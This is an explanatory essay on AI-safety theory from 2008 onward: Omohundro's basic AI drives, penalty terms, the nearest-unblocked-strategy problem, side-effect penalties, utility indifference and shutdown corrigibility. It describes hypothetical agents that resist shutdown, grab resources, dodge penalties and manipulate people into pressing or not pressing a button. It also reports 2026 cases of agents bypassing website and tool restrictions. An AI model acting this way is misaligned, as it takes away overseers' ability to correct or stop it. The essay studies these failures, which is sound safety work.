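# Safe-AI scaffolding and other remedies proposed for harmful AI drives, 2008–2014

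## The drives argument and what a remedy has to do

In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable artificial intelligence that pursues a goal will try to keep itself running, keep its goal unchanged, gather resources and improve itself. These tendencies are known as the basic AI drives. He argued that they will appear even if programmers don't build them in, because each helps with nearly every goal a system might have, and he concluded that designers must counteract them or expect harm. Over the following years, he and others worked out remedies. Some change the system's goal, while others limit what it can do or alter the incentives around it. Omohundro's most ambitious proposal, safe-AI scaffolding, is a plan to build intelligent systems under mathematically proven limits and use them to design more powerful ones.

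Omohundro came to the subject from physics and programming. On his website, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, he lists a doctorate in physics from Berkeley, a computer science professorship at the University of Illinois, the parallel programming language StarLisp and the 3D graphics of the mathematics program Mathematica. In 2007 he was running Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build self-improving AI. He also sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted to build the machines he was warning about, and he looked for remedies that would leave them useful.

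### The chess robot

Omohundro's standing example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that he chose chess because it is easy to understand and seems harmless. But in a 2008 conference talk, later published as a transcript (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he predicted that the robot would "basically behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He said it would break into other machines, copy itself, steal, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

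The argument uses the economic concept of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is to the system. For the chess robot, the number could be how many games it wins. The robot can rarely be sure what an action will lead to, so it has to work with expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational system, in the economists' sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

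Some invented numbers show how this leads to trouble. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, and puts the chance of unplugging at 10%. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 900 games. Guarding the socket takes time worth 5 games but cuts the chance of unplugging to 1%, which gives 0.99 × 995, or about 985, so the robot guards the socket. Words such as "want", "resist" and "motive" are shorthand for comparisons like this, and the argument doesn't require the robot to fear anything.

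Omohundro wrote the general rule out in a book chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012). Time runs in steps from 1 to $N$. At each step $t$ the system receives a sensation $S_t$ from its surroundings and then takes an action $A_t$. Write $S_{1:N}$ for the whole run of sensations from step 1 to step $N$, and likewise for actions, and let $a$ stand for an action the system might take now. The rational action, marked with an $R$, is then

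$$A^R_t=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_{S_{t+1:N}}U(S_{1:N})\;P\left(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:t-1},\,a,\,A^R_{t+1:N}\right)$$

For each action, the formula adds up terms for every course that future sensations could take. Each term is the utility $U$ of a course multiplied by the probability $P$ that the system assigns to it, given what the system has done so far and will do later. "Argmax" means choosing the action with the largest sum.

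The goal sits entirely in $U$ and the beliefs entirely in $P$. Greater intelligence improves the beliefs and the search for the best action, but it leaves $U$ as it was, so a cleverer chess robot becomes better at getting chess wins and no more considerate. The later actions in the formula also carry an $R$. The system is counting on its future self to go on choosing by the same rule and the same $U$, which is why a change of goal looks like a loss in advance. (Strictly, the formula does not describe a machine that can rewrite itself. Omohundro acknowledged "subtleties" there when he restated it in 2013.)

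No computer could follow this rule as written. The straightforward calculation takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ steps, where $S$ is the number of possible sensations, $A$ the number of possible actions and $N$ the horizon in moves. With ten sensations, ten actions and a horizon of twenty moves, that is about $2\times10^{41}$ steps. Real systems must approximate, which raises the question of why they should approximate this rule rather than another.

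Omohundro's early answer was that any other way of choosing leaves a system open to pointless losses. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend its money travelling in circles, and a system able to inspect its own design would have reason to repair such a fault. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because a system open to such losses may seldom suffer them, and would then gain little from becoming fully rational. Omohundro also recalled blunter objections from people who stood up at his lectures, red in the face, and shouted that "economics doesn't describe intelligence".

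By 2013 he also had a more practical answer, that designers will build systems this way on purpose. His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. By his figures, each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, often against a rocket worth a few hundred dollars that may land in an empty field. The control software has to weigh the expected harm from a rocket against the expected cost of intercepting it, and its designers will want it to do so as consistently as possible because lives are at stake.

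### Why the drives follow

The drives follow almost directly for a system that chooses roughly in this way. A chess robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to protect itself. If someone reprogrammed it to play checkers as well, it would play less chess. That is a loss by its present utility function, so it has a reason to protect its goal. More computers would improve its play and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire resources, and nothing in its goal counts against theft. A better search algorithm takes some effort once and improves every later game, so the robot has a reason to improve itself.

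Omohundro's lists of drives vary from text to text. In 2007 he named efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. The 2012 chapter adds replication and lists goal preservation separately. All the lists share the same definition of a drive as a tendency that arises in systems with many different goals because it helps with nearly all of them. There are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, which has no reason to protect its power supply. Omohundro set such "perverse" goals aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

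*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and every remedy depends on the second half of that definition. Omohundro had made the same point in economic terms a few months earlier, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. He said that a system need not follow drives that contradict its top-level goals, but that there is "an economic cost to not doing them", and the system will follow them unless it gets an explicit payoff for refraining.

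In the invented example, suppose the designer subtracts 100 from the robot's score whenever it guards the socket. Guarding is now worth about 885 and doing nothing is still worth 900, so the robot leaves the socket alone. The drive is still there, though. If the robot came to believe that the chance of unplugging was 30%, doing nothing would be worth only 700, and it would go back to guarding. A counterweight like this has to exceed whatever the drive is worth in the situation the system actually meets.

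The robot that holds back also wins fewer games than one that does not, roughly 900 compared with 985 in the first case. The difference hardly matters for a single machine in a laboratory, but it may matter a great deal when systems compete. In a series of posts from February 2013 that includes *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro argued that harmful systems can use their resources more efficiently because they have no safety limits. Safe systems would therefore need more resources than harmful ones to keep up.

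### The texts, 2007 to 2014

Omohundro first presented the argument to a large audience of about 1,000 people at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007. His remedy then was mostly to choose the right goals. He compared AI designers to the American founders writing a constitution. He suggested goals with built-in limits on resource use, but warned that the systems would always be under pressure to acquire more.

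Omohundro then posted *The Basic AI Drives* in November 2007 and revised it in January. IOS Press published it in February 2008 in the proceedings of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities rather than a single skill). On 3 March he presented a ten-minute version at the University of Memphis, where he was pessimistic about blocking the drives one by one. He called trying to stop such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task" and said it was better to accept self-improvement and make sure that the improved systems behaved well.

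By March 2012, when he posted a preprint of *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, Omohundro had a programme of remedies. The chapter covers techniques for counteracting the drives and then the scaffolding strategy. It appeared in Springer's *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2013). The book carries a 2012 copyright, but the hardcover came out in April 2013.

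In between, Omohundro gave a keynote at a conference at St Anne's College, Oxford, held on 10 and 11 December 2012 according to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, an editorial by Vincent Müller, one of the organisers. The abstract Omohundro posted, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012), divides the problem into three questions: how people can build useful, partly autonomous systems with high confidence that they will do no harm, how people can detect badly designed or malicious systems and protect themselves against them, and how they can make sure that more advanced systems serve human values over the longer term. For building safe systems, he proposed mathematical proof combined with very restricted environments for the early machines.

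The keynote grew into a journal article. On 26 February 2013 Omohundro posted a preprint and excerpts, in which he no longer treated self-improvement as something designers have to accept, and included a limit on it among those that early systems should provably obey. The final version, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), is dated 3 July 2014 but was online by April. That month, Omohundro (2014) reported in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* that it had become the most downloaded paper in the journal's history. The publisher had issued a press release about chess robots and Judgment Day. Most of the articles that followed focused on the dangers, and only some also covered the proposals for safe development.

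### Three questions for every remedy

The proposals differ so much in kind that it helps to put the same questions to each.

A remedy may counter only some of the drives. A fixed energy budget limits the chess robot's resource acquisition, but it gives the robot no reason to let anyone rewrite its goal. Because the drives also support one another, a remedy for one may depend on a remedy for another. A robot free to alter its own program could remove its energy budget, which is why Omohundro asked for limits on self-improvement that would keep the other limits in place.

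A remedy can change the system's goals, the actions available to it, or the consequences of those actions. In the formula, a designer can alter $U$ so that the harmful action scores badly, or shrink the set of actions from which the system chooses. Changing the consequences leaves both alone. For example, laws, trading partners and rival machines can make theft counterproductive for a robot whose only goal is still chess. These differences matter when checking whether a remedy works. Omohundro pointed out that the meaning of a rule inside the utility function depends on the system's own model of the world, so it may differ from what the designers intended. A limit imposed from outside depends on the designers' model, which can also be wrong.

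A remedy can fail if it leaves the system a motive to get round it. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro imagined using barriers in the operating system to keep a robot away from its own code. If rewriting the code would serve its goal, the robot "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". He then imagined giving it a revulsion against changing its code, but saw that it could still build a separate agent to run the improved program, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that. A robot with a penalty for going near cash machines could rob people a few steps further away. In each case, the designer has closed one route to a result that the utility function still ranks highly, and a more intelligent system will find more of the other routes. Mathematical proof alone does not solve this problem, because a proof about a machine holds only as far as its description of the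 machine is accurate. Omohundro warned that a system with a reason to break its limits would look for places where the description is wrong.

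## Writing penalties for harm into the goal

The most direct way to stop a machine from doing a particular harm is to make the harm count against its goal. In Omohundro's framework, this means adding to the utility function a penalty term that lowers the score of outcomes containing the harm. An earlier version of the idea worked in a much safer setting, and understanding why it worked there makes it easier to see why it fails for the chess robot.

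### Asimov's law for planning programs

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a real program could obey it. Their hypothetical examples are ordinary accidents. A robot fills a pothole but leaves the steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has copied to tape.

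They wrote their answer for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to a goal. The user gives the planner two kinds of condition. A "dont-disturb" condition requires a statement that is true when the plan starts to still be true after every step. A "restore" condition requires it to be true again by the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise. A dont-disturb condition outranks the user's orders, so if the agent can free disk space only by destroying unsaved files, it should refuse. Orders outrank restore conditions, because a user who wants a job done will usually put up with some mess.

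Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each condition. Suppose the condition is that every file must either exist on disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a paper. It has four possible repairs. It can "disavow" the threat if the effect was already true at the start, which fails here because the paper exists. If the action does harm only in certain circumstances, it can "confront" the threat by preventing those circumstances, but deleting the paper removes it from disk in all circumstances. It can "evade" the threat by adding a step that keeps the condition true, such as copying the paper to tape first. If none of these works, it must refuse the action and look for another.

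Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function but decided against it because it would require too much computation. A planner with a utility function has to find the best plan, and in the worst case it must compare all of them. Their planner stops at the first plan that meets the goal and the conditions. This also matters for safety, because such a planner doesn't search for the gap in its conditions that would yield the most utility.

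The planner was also designed for a world in which it had complete and correct knowledge, nothing else changed its surroundings, and every action had fully predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni regarded weakening these assumptions as the most important problem they left open. They also had no full answer for how much harm to allow when a task makes some unavoidable, as when making an omelette requires breaking eggs, or for harm done by other people. They considered extending the conditions to everybody's actions, but suspected that users would find such an agent "extremely annoying", and it might tidy up while someone was still working.

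### The cash machine

Omohundro's robots act in the open world and look for the best action available. In the 2008 talk, he described a system given a revulsion against changing its own code. The system could still run a better program through a separate agent or an added layer of software, because the penalty applies to changing the code, while the benefit comes from running the better program, wherever it runs. The added layer reads its instructions from something like an ordinary data file, which the system could rewrite without changing its original code. Omohundro compared blocking such routes to whacking moles.

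His 2012 chapter describes the same pattern in a series of thefts. The designers penalise the chess robot for coming within 10 feet of a cash machine, so it robs people just outside that distance. They teach it that stealing money is wrong, so it steals something else or finds a way to get money that doesn't count as stealing. They make it wrong for the robot to take things by force, so it hires people to act for it.

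To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it sticks to chess. A robbery at the machine succeeds nine times in ten and brings money worth 250 more wins, while a failed one loses 250 wins, so its expected utility is 1,000 + 225 − 25 = 1,200. A robbery just outside the 10-foot line is worth 1,190 because a few more victims escape. Stealing and selling phones is worth 1,150, and hiring a robber, who takes a share, is worth 1,120. Each penalty subtracts 500, and the designers add one at a time, from left to right. The best action in each column is in bold.

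| Action | No penalty | Penalty for being within 10 feet | Also for stealing money | Also for taking things by force |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rob people at the machine | **1,200** | 700 | 200 | −300 |
| Rob people just outside 10 feet | 1,190 | **1,190** | 690 | 190 |
| Take phones by force and sell them | 1,150 | 1,150 | **1,150** | 650 |
| Hire someone to rob people | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 | **1,120** |
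| Only play chess | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first penalty works as Omohundro said it would. It exceeds the gain from robbing at the machine, so the robot stops robbing there and gets 10 fewer games. After three penalties, the robot still gets 120 more games from crime than from honest play.

Raising the penalties from 500 to 5,000 would not change any of the bold entries, because the robot never pays the penalties it has learned to avoid. The guarded power socket in the earlier example was a different kind of failure: there the penalty covered the right action and was too small. Here the trouble is coverage. Write $EU(a)$ for the expected utility of action $a$, $B$ for the set of actions that some penalty covers, and $h$ for harmless chess. However large the penalties are, the robot reliably chooses $h$ over harm only if

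$$EU(a)<EU(h)\quad\text{for every harmful action } a \text{ outside } B.$$

A longer list enlarges $B$, but the designers have to think of every harmful action worth more than 1,000 games, and the robot only has to find one they missed. (A larger penalty does have some effect when the robot can't measure distances exactly. A 2% chance of straying inside the line costs it 10 expected games at a penalty of 500 and 100 at a penalty of 5,000, so it will stand further back. At some point it would also gain a reason to get rid of the cash machines.)

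Omohundro's diagnosis was that people find it much easier to describe the behaviour they want than to anticipate all the behaviour they don't. He also noted that a system may be motivated to obey a constraint in its utility function but not be clever enough to find the actions that obey it. He therefore preferred to combine the search for good actions with built-in actions that provably meet the constraint.

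### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital, an online reference work with many entries on AI alignment, later named the pattern *Nearest unblocked strategy*. According to that entry, if programmers penalise the action a system ranks highest, the next-best action may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the replacement may be just as dangerous as the original.

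Arbital's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tidies files and tells jokes, but when its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 units of utility for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise all the known drugs, and it plans research into a new one. Later patches lead it to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to plan an advertising campaign. After the last patch it goes back to helping landladies with the rubbish, and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit its goals against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains directly.

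This version gives more weight to time than Omohundro's cash machine does. Each patch works for the options the system can think of at that moment, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence of how a more capable successor will behave. The entry says to expect the problem when three conditions hold: the system is searching for whatever achieves some result, the domain is too rich for the designers to list all the alternatives (unlike noughts and crosses), and the designers cannot specify exactly what they value. The chess robot meets all three. Its designers can define a win, but not everything else they would like it to leave intact on the way. Arbital advises letting the system use only kinds of strategy that people have approved, instead of listing the ones to penalise.

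A commenter on the entry agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it mattered, arguing that sensible people will not build a maximiser and restrain it with ad hoc penalties, a design that "looks totally doomed". One of the entry's editors replied that advanced systems will probably maximise something over a rich space of options anyway.

The AI agents in use in 2026 are language models connected to software tools. Nobody writes out a utility function for them to maximise, so they test the theory only loosely, but they do work around obstacles. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to force a task through with aggressive or out-of-bounds methods when they got stuck, instead of asking the user.

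Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases, its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data it was not supposed to have, and in others it got round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it went around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic also thought that clearer statements of what each task allowed might have prevented some of the failures, so vague instructions, rather than a drive, may explain part of the behaviour. Still, when one route was blocked, a capable system took another.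 Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations instead of relying on a longer list of prohibitions, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### Regions the agent does not care about

A goal that penalizes a list of harms assigns zero value to everything not on the list. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved that in a simple model, an agent generally won't leave alone the parts of the world it is indifferent to.

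In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent can act in each one, and some actions consume or produce resources that it can use in other regions. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region, and it is "indifferent" to a region if it assigns every state there the same utility. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that may need resources to start but returns them all and includes at least one step that yields something new. Building solar panels is an example.

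The first theorem is that if a cheap lunch in an indifferent region fits alongside some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources there. The agent could still choose another optimal strategy that doesn't. The second theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without outside resources. If resources from the indifferent region would let it get more than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes some of them.

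A third theorem bears directly on penalties. Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most $\Delta u$ to it. Every optimal strategy still extracts resources there if they raise the utility available elsewhere above $u+\Delta u$. If a town's land would give the chess robot 300 more wins and the town's fate is worth at most 200 wins to it, the robot takes something from the town. If the town's fate is worth up to 400 wins, the theorem no longer applies, but the town is not guaranteed to be safe.

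Even an agent's strong interest in a region may not protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning (destroying) a bit and spends a unit to flip one. It wants ones, and it weights some regions more heavily than others. If a region has no weight and there are enough zeros elsewhere to flip, the agent burns every bit in it, or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent turns its bits into ones or burns them, leaving at most one zero. In both cases, anyone living there who preferred the original pattern loses it.

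The proofs assume an agent that can find the optimal strategy, stands outside the world it acts on, and faces regions of that world that affect one another only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged these limits and said that the model can't be used to predict when a real system with limited computing power would begin to behave this way. They saw two ways to avoid this behaviour: build something other than a powerful maximiser, or give the maximiser a goal that captures what people want for the places where they live.

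### Penalising side effects in general

Another reply to the problem of lists is to stop naming harms and penalise large changes of any kind. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, trace this line of work from early penalties on irreversible or large-scale changes to "relative reachability", which penalises an agent for reducing its ability to reach desirable states, and on to "attainable utility preservation". The last of these gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that greatly changes how well it could pursue them. In situation $s$, the score of action $a$ is

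$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

Here $R$ is the score for the task, $a_0$ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and $Q_i$ is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal $i$ after acting. The denominator puts the change on a common scale, and $\lambda$ sets how much the change matters.

Suppose the chess robot has two auxiliary goals, playing draughts and delivering parcels. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each. With the money from a robbery, it could score 13 on each. The total change is 6 out of 20, or 0.3, so with $\lambda$ at 1,000 the penalty is 300 games, more than the robbery is worth. The penalty is the same for any method that leaves the robot equally well equipped for other goals, no matter how far it stood from the cash machine or whether it stole phones. This improves on the list because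 it penalises resource acquisition itself. But the robot would also receive the same penalty for winning the money as a chess prize.

The formula also leaves designers with the difficult choices of $\lambda$ and a baseline. Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires the agent to work out the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and offers no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their version adjusts $\lambda$ during use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) explains that using the starting state as the baseline can penalise an agent for changes it did not cause. Using a world in which the agent had never acted avoids this, but can penalise it repeatedly for a single action. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

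*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes a more basic difficulty, which is that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own future options. If the chess robot breaks a stranger's window, it can still play draughts and deliver parcels as well as before, so the penalty is close to zero. The paper instead sets a condition on harm to the person affected, and the agent may pursue its goal only while meeting that condition. It contrasts this with an earlier method that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only as far as a set loss of performance allows. Weld and Etzioni had ranked safety above the task for a similar reason.

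Side effects remain common in practice. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests carried the highest risk, but unambiguous tasks still averaged 8.4%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless request but does harm along the way, for example by deleting unrelated files, which is almost exactly the accident Weld and Etzioni imagined in 1994.

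Agents can also do damage by helping one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave language-model agents tasks that contained traps. On those tasks, 43.7% of the favours the agents completed harmed a team that was not present, although a safe alternative existed each time. The researchers point out that confining each agent to its own task would rule out such favours, but would also forbid harmless help. Some developers put restrictions outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that grant each tool call only the permissions it needs, or block actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are advisory under its specification.

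## Removing the motive to resist shutdown

Each penalty for robbery blocked one way for the chess robot to get money, but the robot still wanted money. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed removing a motive instead. His method, utility indifference, addresses only the robot's drive to stay switched on. It changes the utility function so that the robot loses no utility by being shut down and therefore has no reason to resist.

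### Armstrong's compensation

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator, or of the person, before doing anything else. But if the AI valued its own destruction as highly as success, capturing the detonator would be an extra step that could go wrong and would gain it nothing. If the AI then turned on people, it would most likely leave the detonator working. The method keeps the emergency measure usable but does not make the AI loyal.

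The construction starts from an event $X$ with two outcomes, $X=1$ if the explosives go off and $X=0$ if they don't. Take all the possible futures $\omega$ that share the same history up to that moment. Let $U(E_1)$ be the average utility, by the AI's original function $u$, of the futures in which $X=1$, and $U(E_0)$ the average of those in which $X=0$. Armstrong keeps $u$ for the futures in which the AI survives and replaces it in the others with

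$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)$$

The subtraction removes the average value of the futures in which the AI is destroyed, and the addition replaces it with the average value of the futures in which the AI survives. Both groups of futures now average $U(E_0)$, so the AI gains nothing by making either more likely. A designer who can edit $u$ can make this change without understanding $u$, which matters because Armstrong had in mind goals too complicated for people to follow.

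Armstrong wanted $X$ to be something like a quantum measurement, whose odds stay fixed. If the AI became certain that the explosives would go off, $U(E_0)$ would be an average over no futures, which is zero divided by zero. Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* advises against making the AI believe that the explosives will never fire, although this could produce the same behaviour. The AI would have to believe something impossible while still preferring to survive, and it might work out what people had done and correct its beliefs.

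### A button for the chess robot

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, with Armstrong among the co-authors, applied the idea to a shutdown button. In their model the agent takes a first action $a_1$, people either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a second action. It has one utility function, $U_N$, for normal operation and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent's score is $U_N$. If somebody does, its score is $U_S+f(a_1)$, where the compensating term is

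$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a_1]-E[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1]$$

Here $E$ is the expected value. We can see what the term does by replacing the chess robot's power socket with a shutdown button that the robot can obstruct, and keeping the numbers from the first section. After a press, $U_S$ gives 1 point for shutting down and 0 for carrying on.

| | Leave the button alone | Obstruct it |
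|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a press | 10% | 1% |
| Value if nobody presses | 1,000 | 995 |
| Value of shutting down after a press | 1 | 1 |
| Compensation $f$ | 999 | 994 |
| Expected utility without compensation | 900.1 | **985.1** |
| Expected utility with compensation | **1,000** | 995 |

With compensation, the robot leaves the button alone, and would still do so if the chance of a press were 30% or 90%. The 100-point penalty for guarding the socket had failed at 30%. The robot also shuts down when told to, because by then its first action has fixed $f$. Only $U_S$ still affects its choice, and shutting down scores one point more than carrying on.

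A fixed reward for shutting down is much harder to get right. In this example the robot obstructs the button if the reward is below 945. If it could also give up 5 wins to provoke people until the chance of a press rose to 90%, it would do so for any reward above about 1,001. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an agent has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too low and to cause it if the reward is too high, perhaps by deliberately doing harm until somebody presses the button. The safe range shrinks as manipulation gets easier, and it moves whenever the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from a shutdown than its designers allowed for. The compensating term adjusts to such changes automatically.

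### What indifference leaves out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the corrigibility report's four authors worked, announced the report on 18 October 2014 in *New paper*, which presented it as describing a new problem area. The report calls a system corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. The system must also not deceive or manipulate them, must repair or report broken safety measures, and must ensure that any system it builds meets the same conditions. The report dismisses penalties for deception as a way to achieve this, comparing them to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

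For the shutdown button, Soares and colleagues set five requirements, and utility indifference clearly meets only the first.

| Requirement | Utility indifference |
|---|---|
| Shut down when somebody presses the button | Met |
| Have no motive to prevent a press | Met for simple manipulation, but not in general |
| Have no motive to cause a press | Met for simple manipulation, but not in general |
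| Build successors and helpers only if they obey shutdown too | Failed |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Met, but with distorted choices |

The compensation, $f$, causes the failure over successors. Suppose the robot is writing software for a fleet of helper machines, and making them obey the button would mean one fewer win. Even if $U_S$ deducts a million points when the helpers keep working after a press, the robot won't give up the win, because $f$ would rise by a million to offset the deduction. For the same reason, it would not give up any wins to repair a broken button, and it would dismantle a working one if the parts would gain it half a win.

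The second and third requirements fail in a stranger way, because before any press, an agent with this utility function acts as if the button will never be pressed. In the report's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average, but the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Once the arm exists, the only futures without a press are those with heads, so the agent's expected utility is 10. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. If there were already a mechanism that pressed the button on heads, the agent would have a motive to remove it.

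The case of the arm and the coin is harmless, but an agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down in exactly those cases. Armstrong's original construction avoided this problem by using a quantum measurement. People, however, press buttons because of what they see, which an agent can influence.

Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the compensation from what would have happened, instead of from what the agent learns from the absence of a press, might fix the coin problem. They considered the successor problem harder because it lies in the balancing itself. They wrote that a later version of indifference, in Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, avoids that failure, but that the agent would still act on what amount to false beliefs and take bad gambles. Holtman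 (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, built a safety layer whose agents do acquire a motive to protect its key parts. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warned that a hostile one might contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

All of this work assumes that someone can define "off". If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the cranes immediately could injure people, but dismantling the site safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

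### Switching off when anything is unexpected

Omohundro had run into the difficulty of programming a shutdown before Armstrong's paper. In a talk on 19 March 2008, *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, he described a chess machine that he had at first thought trivially safe. It would run on particular hardware for a year, play the world champion and turn itself off, and its utility function would make any failure to turn off a terrible outcome. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that, at the end of the year, the machine can't be certain that a year has passed or that its opponent was the real champion. With so much at stake, even a tiny doubt is a reason to stay on and investigate, possibly with every resource it can find.

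Omohundro tried assigning zero utility to any world that differed from the machine's model of it. The machine would then have no reason to find out that its model was wrong, and he admitted that he didn't know what to make of this. Tyler's undated reply, *Stopping Superintelligence*, called the analysis "sloppy". Tyler argued that designers control the value the machine places on being off and can keep it equal at all times to the expected utility of staying on. This is essentially Armstrong's compensation. Tyler also foresaw that a machine's helpers might carry on after the machine itself had stopped. To prevent this, Tyler proposed having the machine count its "minions" as part of itself and, before anyone switches it off, putting it into an idle state in which it gains only by stopping its former activities.

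By 2012, Omohundro had moved shutdown out of the utility function. His chapter of that year makes it a built-in action that the system generally falls back on when anything is not as expected. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), he made the trigger more definite by having the system shut down if any parameter of its environment leaves tightly specified bounds. Slides from Self-Aware Systems' *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011) had already listed reliable shutdown among the properties to prove.

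Unlike a button, the fallback works when nobody is watching. It can also stop a system that is failing in ways its operators don't yet understand. But it leaves the chess robot with its motive to resist shutdown. Every automatic shutdown still deprives the robot of future wins, so it has a reason to keep the sensors reading normally, whatever is happening around them. Omohundro recognised the general danger and also asked for utility functions that make systems "want" to obey their constraints. Indifference could supply part of that, since a compensated robot would not give up even one win to fool its sensors.

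Rewarding the robot for shutting down would be riskier, because it might then create the surprise that triggers the shutdown. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless defends systems that aim at their own shutdown. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm, so the goal would act as a tripwire. Goldstein acknowledges that the system might manipulate people into shutting it down but considers this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

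### Formal work since 2024

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, dropped the assumption that a system can rank every pair of outcomes. The aim in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) is to have agents that shut down when people want them to and otherwise pursue their goals competently. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley first showed how hard this is for agents that meet six conditions. One is that their preferences are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that they care about tampering with the shutdown button only because it changes the chances of different outcomes. These agents interfere with the button whenever they prefer the resulting chances.

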